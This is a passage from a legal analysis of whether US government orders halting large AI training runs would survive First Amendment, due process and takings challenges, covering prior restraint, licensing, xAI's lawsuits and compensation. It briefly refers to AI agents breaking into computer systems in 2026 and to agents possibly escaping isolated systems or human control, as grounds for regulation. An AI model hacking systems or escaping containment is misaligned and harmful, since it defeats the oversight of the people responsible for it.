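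*Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* is the best guide to how much proof a court would require of a danger that has not yet occurred. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations because it feared that many stations would otherwise fail. In 1994 the Supreme Court said the government had to show that the harm was "real, not merely conjectural", and sent the case back for more evidence. Three years later, with tens of thousands of pages in the record, the Court upheld the law by five votes to four. Most of the feared closures had not happened, but the majority held that Congress may act on a reasonable prediction.

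The government could cite the AI agents' break-ins in summer 2026 and the developers' warnings. It would also need evidence connecting the size of a training run to the ability it fears, such as tests showing that each larger model could break into more systems. Evidence of hacking would do little to justify a halt based on fears that AI will escape human control altogether.

How much a court deferred to a prediction would depend partly on who made it. In the cable case, the Court deferred to a Congress that had held years of hearings. An official who orders a halt in a letter without reasons, like the June letter about Fable 5, gives a judge very little to defer to.

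Suppose five developers plan training runs above 10^26 operations and forty plan runs above 10^25, and all the evidence of dangerous hacking comes from models above the higher figure. A threshold of 10^26 would be fairly easy to defend. A threshold of 10^25 would stop 35 more developers with almost no evidence against them. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law with a similar flaw. The law kept people 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics across the state, although the state's evidence of crowding mainly concerned one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings.

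*McCullen* is the developer's best case on how closely the order must fit its purpose. The Court held that Massachusetts had to show it had seriously tried or considered milder measures, not just that its own rule was easier to enforce. The developer could propose keeping agents offline during training or requiring outside checks before release. The government would cite TikTok's case, where the justices gave Congress wide freedom to choose among solutions. Under either decision, the government would have a stronger case if the record showed why milder measures would fail, perhaps because agents had already escaped from supposedly isolated systems.

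**Duration and exemptions.** A twelve-month halt is easier to defend if the government can say what it needs the time for, such as developing reliable tests. If the tests are ready after four months, the remaining eight are hard to justify. The developer can still publish papers and sell its existing models during the halt, and courts usually count such alternatives in a rule's favour.

Exempting small training runs should not raise a free speech problem. An exemption for models that give medical advice would be riskier, because it depends on what the model talks about. One provision of the TikTok law had a similar weakness, an exclusion for travel and product review apps, but the Court did not have to consider it because it did not affect TikTok. An order could more safely exempt any model that fails a standard test of hacking ability, whatever the model talks about.

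The government would probably win this part of the case if Congress passed the order after hearings and set a threshold that the evidence supports, but it could well lose if an official acting alone issued an order with a low threshold and no end date.

### An order aimed at what a model can explain

An order can also define the forbidden model by its abilities, and then the wording matters a great deal.

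| The order forbids training | Likely review, if the order restricts speech |
|---|---|
| Any model above 10^26 operations | Intermediate |
| A model that can break into computers by itself | Probably intermediate |
| A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent | Probably strict |
| A model that criticises the government | Strict, and almost certain to fail |

The government can argue that it is regulating a function when it restricts a model's ability to break into computers, but explaining chemistry to a reader is communication. Mark and Scher first call a ban on weapons instructions more like a ban on conduct, but later accept that such instructions would still be speech and that safety tests based on a model's text may have to pass strict scrutiny.

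The government can't avoid strict scrutiny by calling its rule a regulation of conduct. California tried this when it barred employers from punishing workers who skipped meetings about religion or politics. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit reviewed the law under strict scrutiny because it applied only when an employer expressed an opinion on those subjects, as National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Keeps California’s “Captive Audience” Meeting Ban on Hold* reports.

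Courts sometimes uphold laws under strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, Americans wanted to teach Kurdish and Tamil groups how to settle disputes peacefully, but the government had listed both groups as terrorist organisations. The Supreme Court reviewed the ban on such help under a demanding standard and upheld it by six votes to three, without requiring proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher argue that regulators could use this decision to defend limits on models that help people make biological weapons, and could define the risk with criteria already in developers' safety policies.

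That is probably the government's best argument, but it goes well beyond *Holder*. The Court stressed that the law covered only help given to, or coordinated with, known foreign terrorist groups. A developer offers its model to the general public, and almost none of its users are terrorists.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the Supreme Court rejected California's studies linking violent video games to aggression in children because they showed a correlation but did not prove that the games caused harm. A test showing that a model can describe a weapon would face the same objection unless it also showed that the description helped someone who could not have made the weapon using library sources.

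### Newspapers and the hydrogen bomb

A publication ban is also a prior restraint, meaning that it stops speech before it occurs, and courts are much more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment afterwards. If a newspaper prints a libel, the victim can sue and a court can examine what the newspaper said, but if a judge blocks the article, the public never sees it and can't tell whether the judge was right.

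*Near v. Minnesota* (1931) concerned a Minneapolis newspaper that had accused local officials of protecting gangsters. A judge had closed it under a law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" papers. The Supreme Court overturned the order 5–4, saying the government could stop publication only in exceptional cases, such as when a paper would reveal the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

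Forty years later the government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost by six votes to three. The Court said in an opinion of only a few paragraphs that the government had not met its heavy burden. Mark and Scher treat "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" as the Court's test, but the phrase comes from a separate opinion by Justice Stewart, which only Justice White joined. Courts and lawyers often use it as the standard anyway, though a government lawyer could argue that a majority never adopted it.

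The government did better in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to print "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". The author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked out the bomb's design largely from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren feared that the article could help a country build a bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let a reader build one at home. He blocked publication because nuclear war could not be undone. He could also rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons whoever produces it. The government had no such statute in the Pentagon Papers case.

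Six months later a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article. No appeals court reviewed Warren's decision, so other judges need not follow it. The episode is also a practical argument against publication bans, because other people had the same public sources as Morland and one of them made the information public anyway.

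Suppose the example developer wants to publish a paper on its new training method, and officials fear that a hostile government will use the method. A reader would still need thousands of chips and several months to train a model, and would then have to use it for an attack. Harm would follow much less directly than from publishing a troopship's sailing date. The government would also have a weaker case than it would for blocking information about a hydrogen bomb, because everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do.

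The government would have a much stronger case for blocking a paper that listed unrepaired flaws the developer's model had found in hospital software, because the harm could begin the day it was published. But a judge would probably allow only a short delay while the software's makers fixed the flaws, not a permanent ban.

### Why a training ban is easier to defend

Under a training ban, the developer can still describe its method, criticise the order and publish every result it already has, because the ban does not restrict what anyone may say.

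*Alexander v. United States* (1993) supports this distinction. Ferris Alexander owned a chain of adult bookshops and cinemas. After a jury convicted him of racketeering based on selling obscene material, the government seized his businesses, including stock that was legal. He argued that the seizure was a prior restraint, but six of the nine justices disagreed. The majority noted that he could open a new bookshop the next day with other money. The seizure only took away assets he had used to communicate and did not forbid future communication, as a prior restraint does.

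The comparison helps a government that stops training or seizes chips for reasons unrelated to speech. It is imperfect because Alexander had committed crimes, while a developer under a general order may have done nothing wrong. Alexander could also replace what he lost, but the order bars the developer from training a large model on anyone's chips.

Model weights are harder to classify. Nobody can recall them once thousands of people have downloaded a copy, so the government would have a strong argument that the damage is irreparable. A ban on releasing them would also target what the file does, so it would probably face intermediate scrutiny at most, while a ban on the accompanying paper would face the presumption against prior restraints.

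The lawsuits by Florida's attorney general and the four nonprofits fall in between, because they ask for injunctions. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral injunction is not automatically a prior restraint, but it must burden no more speech than necessary. This test is slightly stricter than the one for a general law, because a judge can fit an order to what particular defendants did.

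### Licences to train and licences to publish

A government might prefer a licensing system to a complete halt. The main case on licensing speech is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* in Baltimore without doing so, although the state agreed that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the system lacked three safeguards:

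- The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, instead of leaving the exhibitor to prove that it is lawful.
- Before a court rules, the censor may hold up the film only for a short, fixed period.
- The court must decide quickly.

In one earlier Maryland case, the first court decision took four months and the appeal another six. A delay that long can ruin a film's release, and it could also ruin the release of an AI model.

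Mark and Scher use *Freedman* to separate two kinds of prior restraint. A classic restraint bans publication outright, and they count classifying AI research as one. An administrative restraint makes people apply for permission. They think courts would accept this kind if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and put the burden of proof on the government. They warn that an outright moratorium on development would come dangerously close to a classic restraint.

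The distinction is useful for drafting but seems to emphasise the wrong thing. The objection to prior restraint began when English printers needed an official licence to publish. A licensing requirement can be more dangerous to speech than a flat ban because an official decides each application and can quietly refuse a critic. A general order that sets a computation limit gives officials no such choice. So a moratorium may harm a developer far more than a licensing system would, while giving officials less opportunity to censor.

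Whether the official considers the content of the speech matters more. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), Chicago required permits for large gatherings in its parks, whatever their purpose, and the Supreme Court did not require *Freedman*'s safeguards. Mark and Scher take this to mean that a content-neutral system needs none of them. The Court still required adequate standards and effective review by a judge, so giving an official unlimited discretion would be a problem even in a content-neutral system.

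A training licence that depends on computation and security would resemble the park permit. One that depends on how the model answers questions about weapons would need something close to *Freedman*'s safeguards. Fast procedures would probably not be enough to justify licensing research papers. They were enough for films because the censor could lawfully look for obscenity, which is unprotected, but very few papers about AI fall into an unprotected category.

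### xAI's lawsuits

Judges in 2026 have said little about which standard of review applies to AI laws. xAI has brought most of the relevant cases, and only one has produced a ruling on the question.

In the dispute over California's training data law, Judge Bernal thought the required summaries were commercial speech because they help customers compare products. Courts have two tests for such speech. The test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) lets the government require purely factual, uncontroversial statements if they are reasonably related to its aim and not too burdensome. The *Central Hudson* test is a form of intermediate scrutiny.

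Bernal chose *Central Hudson*, the stricter of the two tests, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found it hard to believe that no customer could learn anything from the summaries, but he thought later evidence might show that they are of little use or that California had demanded more than it needed. He concluded, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy, that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but not the likelihood it needed to have the law suspended.

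*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that courts disagree about what counts as commercial speech and which test to use. The Ninth Circuit has upheld a required notice about radiation from mobile phones under the test that is easier for the government to meet. But it blocked a law that made social media companies report how they handle hate speech and misinformation, because the law required them to speak on contested political topics.

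The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction on November 9, in a ruling on California's climate laws. It let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but found that requiring reports on supply chains and financial risk probably violates the First Amendment, according to Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026). At xAI's hearing nine days later, the judges brought up recent decisions upholding climate and drug price disclosures, Atkins reports.

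These limits on laws that make companies speak would matter if a halt order also required reports. A duty to report how much computation each training run used looks like the duty to report a company's own emissions. A duty to publish an estimate of the chance that a model will escape control looks more like the financial risk report, because the company would have to make a judgment on a disputed question. Reports sent confidentially to a regulator would probably raise fewer objections.

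A Colorado case could have led to a ruling closer to the question of content. xAI sued in April over a law that required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems, but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. The company argued that the law favoured one viewpoint and would force it to change the output of its model, Grok. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Three days later the court paused enforcement with the parties' agreement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

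In May the state replaced the law with a narrower one about notice and consumers' rights, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). xAI can ask for an injunction until 28 days after Colorado finishes its new rules. The court's docket showed no decision on the standard of review by mid-November.

A third case, in Minnesota, did not settle the matter either. xAI challenged a ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge did not discuss the free speech claim and refused on September 4 to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue.

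### Did the Fable 5 negotiations license speech?

When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, new filters blocked more requests about cybersecurity. SpeechMap, a project that measures which topics AI models refuse to discuss, argues in *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* that the government had in effect licensed what the model may say.

SpeechMap's argument starts from how Anthropic got the controls lifted. The Commerce Department tested the old and new safeguards, and Lutnick announced that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. There was no published standard, and users could not find out which limits were the company's choice. Before June, Anthropic could have loosened a filter whenever it liked, but SpeechMap thinks that in practice it no longer can, because the company knows what may happen if officials object. OpenAI released its next model that month only to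 partners the government had approved.

The usual reply is that the filters restrict nobody's speech, since a user can still write the essay without help. SpeechMap answers that this becomes less true as more people write with AI. It also compares the filters to the old licensing laws, which controlled printing presses but did not stop anyone from talking in the street.

The printing press comparison is only partly apt, because the filters targeted help with breaking into computers, which is closer to a tool's function than to an opinion. In SpeechMap's own tests, only a small fraction of answers changed. Some of the silliest refusals, such as blocking the question "what are mitochondria", came from filters that Anthropic had chosen before the government stepped in.

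The criticism is stronger on procedure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as an unlawful prior restraint, although the commission had no power to ban a book. If Commerce had asked Anthropic to block political or scientific discussion as a condition of lifting the controls, *Bantam Books* would apply well. SpeechMap does not show that this happened, and says it is impossible to know because the talks were secret.

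A halt order could create the same problem if it ends only when officials are satisfied with the model's answers. They would then be deciding which answers the model may give users, and a court should require *Freedman*'s safeguards. Officials would not need to consider the next model's answers if the order ended on a fixed date or when the developer fixed a security flaw.

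## What a successful claim would win: money, a hearing or an end to the order

If the example developer wins on free speech, a judge can stop officials from enforcing the halt order. If it wins on due process, it may get only a hearing. If it proves a taking, the government normally has to pay but can keep the order in force. The best claim therefore depends on whether the developer mainly wants to resume training or to recover its losses.

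### Blocking the order

A developer with a free speech claim would usually ask for a preliminary injunction, which suspends the order while the case continues. The developer has to show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and that the public interest favours suspension. The harm is fairly easy to show, because courts treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable. The public interest may be harder to show. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on naval sonar exercises because the Navy's need to train outweighed the possible harm to whales. A government that feared an attack by AI agents would make a similar argument.

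An injunction might also help only the company that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a federal judge's injunction generally may not go further than the plaintiffs need. One developer could therefore win the right to train while rivals that had not sued remained bound by the same order. The Court left open whether a judge reviewing an agency's rule can set it aside for everyone.

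A developer that won only its free speech claim would not recover money for the months it had already lost, because the First Amendment, unlike the Takings Clause, does not itself require payment.

### A hearing, and perhaps the same order again

A judge who finds that officials denied the developer a fair hearing can set the order aside. But officials can then hold the hearing and issue the same order again. If that takes a month, the developer gains a month of training. The judge could instead leave the order in place during the hearing if the danger seemed serious.

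A due process claim is also unlikely to win money. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), Chicago schools suspended two pupils without a hearing. The Supreme Court said that if the schools would have suspended them anyway, the pupils could recover no more than a dollar without proof of some other injury. An AI developer suing the federal government would probably not get even that, because the statute that lets companies challenge agency decisions excludes money damages. The claim is much more useful if a hearing would reveal a mistake, since officials may then drop the order.

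### Why a taking usually brings payment

In *Knick v. Township of Scott, Pennsylvania* (2019), the Supreme Court explained why courts seldom stop a taking. Rose Mary Knick owned 90 acres with a small family graveyard, and her township required all cemeteries to open to the public during the day. The Court held by five votes to four that a government violates the Constitution as soon as it takes property without paying, so the owner can sue in federal court immediately. But courts will not normally block the government's action as long as the owner can get paid later.

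Until the 1870s, an owner whose land the government had taken usually sued the responsible official for trespass. A court could order the government off the land but could not award the land's full value. Congress changed this for federal takings with the Tucker Act of 1887, which lets owners claim payment from the United States. In *Hurley v. Kincaid* (1932), the Supreme Court relied on that act when it refused to stop a federal flood project at the request of an owner whose land lay in its path.

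The rule applies even when the loss is irreversible. A trial judge had barred the Environmental Protection Agency from publishing Monsanto's pesticide data or using them for other applicants. The Supreme Court overturned that ban because Monsanto could claim money afterwards, even though the data could not be made secret again once published. Under the same rule, an AI developer that expects a halt to ruin its unfinished training run would have to claim money afterwards.

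Congress could take away the right to claim under the Tucker Act, but that would probably be a mistake if the government wanted a halt to last, because a judge would have a reason to block an order that left the developer no way to get paid. Courts therefore require Congress to be very clear that it is removing the right. In the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974), the Supreme Court found that the owners of bankrupt railways could still sue for payment, although the law reorganising the railways did not mention it.

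A narrower exception covers laws that require payment. In *Eastern Enterprises*, four Supreme Court justices thought an injunction was the right remedy, since it would be pointless to make a company pay for miners' health care and then sue to get the money back. A ban on training requires no payment, so this exception would not apply.

### Suing in the Court of Federal Claims

A federal takings suit would go roughly like this:

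1. The developer files in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington within six years. An ordinary federal trial court can hear such claims only up to $10,000. A lumber company that brought a multimillion-dollar claim over water rights in the wrong court had its case transferred, according to ELR's *Broughton Lumber Co. v. Yeutter* (1991).
2. A judge decides without a jury whether the developer had private property and whether the government took it.
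3. If so, the judge sets the payment, with interest from the date of the taking.
4. Either side can appeal to the Federal Circuit.
5. The Treasury pays from a permanent fund for court judgments, so Congress does not have to vote on the money.

Takings claims can be very large. *DOJ Asks Judge to Toss Ligado Takings Case* (Neenan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss a $50 billion suit over airwaves that government operations had made unusable for the licence holder. The department argued that a spectrum licence isn't property, and it would probably argue the same about a training licence.

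The Court of Federal Claims can't lift a halt order, so a developer that wants both money and an end to the order needs two lawsuits. Under 28 U.S.C. 1500, that court must dismiss a claim if the developer already has a suit pending elsewhere based on substantially the same facts. Under Federal Circuit precedent, the developer can avoid this bar by filing the claim for money first. Otherwise it has to finish the other case and then file for money before the six-year deadline.

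### Claiming payment for an unlawful order

The arguments in the two lawsuits can also conflict. The developer might argue that no law authorised the order in the suit to stop it, but to get paid it has to show that the taking was "authorized", because the government does not owe compensation for everything an official does without permission.

The main recent case on this problem is the Federal Circuit's *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024). In September 2020, to slow the spread of COVID-19, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred landlords from evicting many tenants who had not paid rent. The ban lasted almost a year, until the Supreme Court indicated that the agency had almost certainly exceeded its powers. The government had spent months defending the ban as lawful, but when landlords asked for compensation, it argued that the ban had been unauthorised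 and that the government therefore owed them nothing.

The Court of Federal Claims accepted that argument in 2022, but the Federal Circuit reversed by two votes to one. Judge Prost wrote that an unlawful order can still count as "authorized" in a takings claim. It is usually enough that officials acted within the normal scope of their duties, for example by applying a statute in good faith, and did not violate an explicit prohibition from Congress. The CDC's job was to prevent the spread of disease, several judges had accepted its reading of the law, and Congress had extended the ban for a month.

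Judge Dyk dissented, arguing that an official who exceeds a statute does not act for the government, so the owner's remedy is to have the order stopped. The Federal Circuit refused to rehear *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025), with three of the ten participating judges dissenting. Dyk warned again that the risk of having to pay would discourage legitimate programmes. Judge Chen supported the decision but thought both readings of "authorized" were reasonable, and asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter.

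The government twice obtained more time to appeal the 2024 decision to the Supreme Court, telling the justices in the Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2025) that it was still assessing the ruling's legal and practical effects. It then let the deadline of November 3, 2025 pass, according to *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025). The decision therefore still binds the Court of Federal Claims.

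The landlords and the government are negotiating a settlement. Multifamily Dive reports that the case had grown to 2,633 claims by the end of August 2026. Earlier complaints asked for $26 billion, but a lawyer for the landlords expects closer to $1 billion.

A developer could rely on *Darby* if the Commerce Department halted training under an honest but mistaken reading of export law, but not if Congress had expressly said that the law did not authorise limits on training. The developer would also have trouble if the wrong official had signed the order. In a 1920 case, an army general took a company's property without approval from the Secretary of War, who alone had the power to take it. The Secretary later approved the taking, but the government owed nothing for the period before the approval.

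Even with *Darby*, a developer would still face the harder problem of showing that a ban on training is a taking even though it doesn't let anyone else use the developer's property. The law isn't settled everywhere even for landlords. *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed* (Riley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in Seattle rejected a similar claim over state and city eviction bans.

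If another court struck down the halt after four months, the developer could still claim compensation for those months. The Supreme Court held in *First English* (1987) that ending a regulatory taking does not cancel the government's duty to pay for the time it lasted.

### What the loss is worth

Compensation is normally the property's market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. For a temporary taking, courts often use the rental value instead. In both cases, courts measure the owner's loss rather than the government's gain.

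Takings awards generally exclude consequential losses, such as lost profits. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), which the Federal Circuit discusses in *Darby*, owners whose land the government had taken could not recover for the business they lost with it. *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) is an exception. The Army had taken over an Omaha laundry for several years, and the Supreme Court said the owner could also claim for the lasting loss of its customers. But the Army was running the laundry itself, so the case is useful against a custody order but much less useful against a ban on training.

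Suppose the example developer could rent out the chips it owns for $3 billion a year if tenants could train on them, but for $2 billion if tenants could only run existing models.

| What the court decides about the twelve-month general order | Payment, before interest |
|---|---|
| It is not a taking | $0 |
| It took the use of the chips for training, measured by a year's rent | $1 billion |
| It took that use, measured by the chips' fall in resale value | $3 billion |
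| It also took the unfinished run, which cannot resume and was worth what it cost | $5 billion |

By far the most likely result is that the developer gets no money. It could get nothing even if it proved a taking, because the Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003) that an owner who has lost nothing is owed no compensation. The developer would have lost nothing if demand for existing models were high enough that the chips still rented for $3 billion.

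The $1 billion and $3 billion measure the same loss in different ways, so the court would not add them. The $3 billion fall in resale value is larger partly because buyers fear a longer halt. If the order ends on time, paying that amount would compensate the developer in part for a longer halt that never happened. The last row is also generous, because a half-trained model may have no buyers at any price.

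Even $5 billion is only a sixth of the $30 billion fall in the company's value. The rest is mainly lost profits and rent on the compute contract, which the government did not take over. If the developer had a one in twenty chance of winning between $1 billion and $5 billion, its claim would be worth $50 million to $250 million before legal costs.

The two sides could also disagree about when the loss ended. A lawyer in the eviction case told Multifamily Dive that some landlords could not get a court date for about six months after the ban ended, and that the parties were discussing how much of that time to count. A developer might need months after an order ended to reassemble its staff and chips. The government would probably call that delay a consequential loss.

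### When the evidence is secret

A developer with a good claim may be unable to prove it without state secrets. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Navy had cancelled a stealth aircraft contract because the two companies building the plane were late, and it wanted them to return $1.35 billion. The companies said the government had caused the delay by withholding what it knew about stealth technology. A trial judge found that the court could not examine that defence without risking the disclosure of state secrets.

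The Supreme Court unanimously left both sides where they were when they sued. The Navy could not recover its money, and the companies could not collect the $1.2 billion they wanted. That result was roughly even-handed because both sides had a large claim. After a halt to AI training, the same approach would favour the government, because only the developer would be asking for money.

Justice Scalia relied on the courts' power to shape remedies for contracts, so the decision may not apply to a constitutional right to payment. But courts have dismissed other kinds of lawsuit that they could not try without exposing secrets. A developer's risk of dismissal is greatest if officials classify the model itself, because the court might then be unable to examine what the unfinished training run could do, and so what it was worth. Closed hearings and lawyers with security clearances would help. If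 only the government's evidence of danger is secret, the developer may be better off, because it can prove its own loss without that evidence.

### How the wording changes the bill

The government's exposure depends on both its chance of losing and how much it would then owe. The table uses the same $3 billion annual rent and leaves out the unfinished training run.

| Order | Chance of a taking | Payment for the chips |
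|---|---|---|
| No training for twelve months | Low | $1 billion to $3 billion |
| No training "until further notice" | Higher | Perhaps $6 billion |
| Government holds the chips for a year | High, unless an exception applies | About $3 billion |
| Government keeps the chips | Very high, unless an exception applies | $10 billion |

The $6 billion assumes that an open-ended ban would cut the chips' resale value from $10 billion to $4 billion because buyers would fear that it might never end. That is a 60% loss, and the Federal Circuit knew of no successful claim where the loss was below 50%. A fixed end date therefore lowers both the chance that a court finds a taking and the compensation the government would owe. The government loses some of that benefit each time it renews the order.

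A government might try to save money by announcing a training ban first and seizing the chips after their price has fallen to $7 billion. In *United States v. Virginia Electric* (1961), the Supreme Court said compensation should not reflect a fall in value caused by the prospect of the taking. The government would answer that the ban was a separate and lawful regulation. That argument would be less convincing the more closely officials had planned the two steps together.

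A general order could cost the government more than an order naming one company. The named company has the better fairness argument, but a general order could produce many claims at once. Suppose, using invented odds, that five developers under a general order each claim $1 billion and each have a 5% chance of winning. The government's expected bill is $250 million. If the order names only one company, which claims $1 billion and has a 15% chance, the expected bill is $150 million. A general order is still safer for a government that mainly wants the halt to survive, because a named company can more easily get its order set aside for retaliation or the lack of a hearing.

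### Compensation schemes in existing laws

Congress has sometimes written payment into laws that restrict dangerous technology. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if publication would harm national security. An order lasts at most a year in peacetime, but officials can renew it. An inventor whose application would otherwise have succeeded can ask the responsible department to pay for the damage the order caused and for any government use of the invention. If the inventor and the department can't agree, the department can pay up to 75% of what it thinks fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest.

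The damage can be hard to prove, because an inventor who is forbidden to show anyone the invention cannot easily find out what buyers would have paid. A developer with an unfinished model would have the same difficulty. A closed trial can partly solve the problem of secret evidence. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), a federal appeals court let a physicist sue under the act over an invention for hiding objects from radar, and said the trial could be closed to the public.

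The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats stopping an activity differently from taking it over. If Congress declares a war or national emergency, regulators may suspend nuclear licences, recover nuclear material and operate private plants. The act requires just compensation for damage caused by recovering the material or operating the plants, but not for damage caused by suspending licences. It also revoked existing patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons and required the government to compensate their owners. Under a halt law that followed this model, the government would pay for chips it seized, but developers would bear the cost of chips left idle.

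Under the pesticide law that Monsanto challenged, a competitor that relied on Monsanto's research in its own application had to offer compensation, and either side could take a dispute to binding arbitration. If Monsanto refused to take part, it lost its claim against the competitor. The Supreme Court read the law as requiring Monsanto to complete this process before suing the government for any shortfall. An AI law could use the same system if it made a halted developer share its safety methods with rivals. The system would not suit a general halt, because no particular company would receive anything to pay for.

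Musser, writing about disclosure rules, recommends arbitration because a court would then be less likely to strike down the whole law or question the amount of compensation. This advice matters most for states, because the Tucker Act already provides a way to compensate companies under most federal laws. Massachusetts lost its tobacco disclosure law partly because the law had no such provision.

### Should the government pay anyway?

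Congress could compensate developers even if the Constitution does not require it. A developer that expects to recover its rent has less reason to sue, hide a training run or move abroad. It could also keep paying its suppliers, which would protect lenders that had no part in creating the danger. Voluntary payments can in principle be quick, whereas the landlords who sued in 2021 were still negotiating in 2026.

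The eviction ban is a useful test because Congress also provided about $46.5 billion in rental assistance. The Federal Circuit remarked that if the money had reached the unpaid landlords, they might have had little left to sue over. The money often didn't reach them in time. *Landlords want $1.5 billion bailout from federal government over lost pandemic payments* (Casey, 2026) reports that landlords complained of red tape and slow state programmes, while a tenants' lawyer said the landlords had already benefited from the aid. A fund for AI developers should be easier to run because it would have fewer applicants, but each would have good lawyers and a reason to overstate its losses.

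The main objection to compensation is that it would pay companies to create danger. Unlike landlords, who did not cause the pandemic, developers choose to start risky training runs. The economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed in 1984 that owners who expect full compensation invest too much in property that the government may later need.

Suppose a training run costs $2 billion and would earn $2.5 billion if finished, but has a 30% chance of proving so dangerous that the government stops it. Without compensation, the developer loses $250 million on average and should not start. If the government refunds the $2 billion whenever it stops the run, the developer gains $350 million on average and should go ahead. The run would then be worth starting only because taxpayers cover the developer's loss if it is stopped.

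That argument is strong against a standing promise to refund future runs, but much weaker against paying for contracts that developers signed before anyone proposed a halt. Congress could set a cut-off date, pay only part of the unavoidable costs and exclude lost profits. If five developers each owed $3 billion in training rent for the year, as in the example, covering half would cost $7.5 billion.

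The Agriculture Department pays farmers for birds it orders them to destroy because of bird flu, but not for birds that have already died of the disease, which gives farmers a reason to report an outbreak early. Since December 2024 it has also required many previously infected farms to pass an inspection of their disease precautions before they can be paid again. An AI fund could similarly pay a developer that reported a dangerous result and stopped, but not one that hid the result until officials found it.
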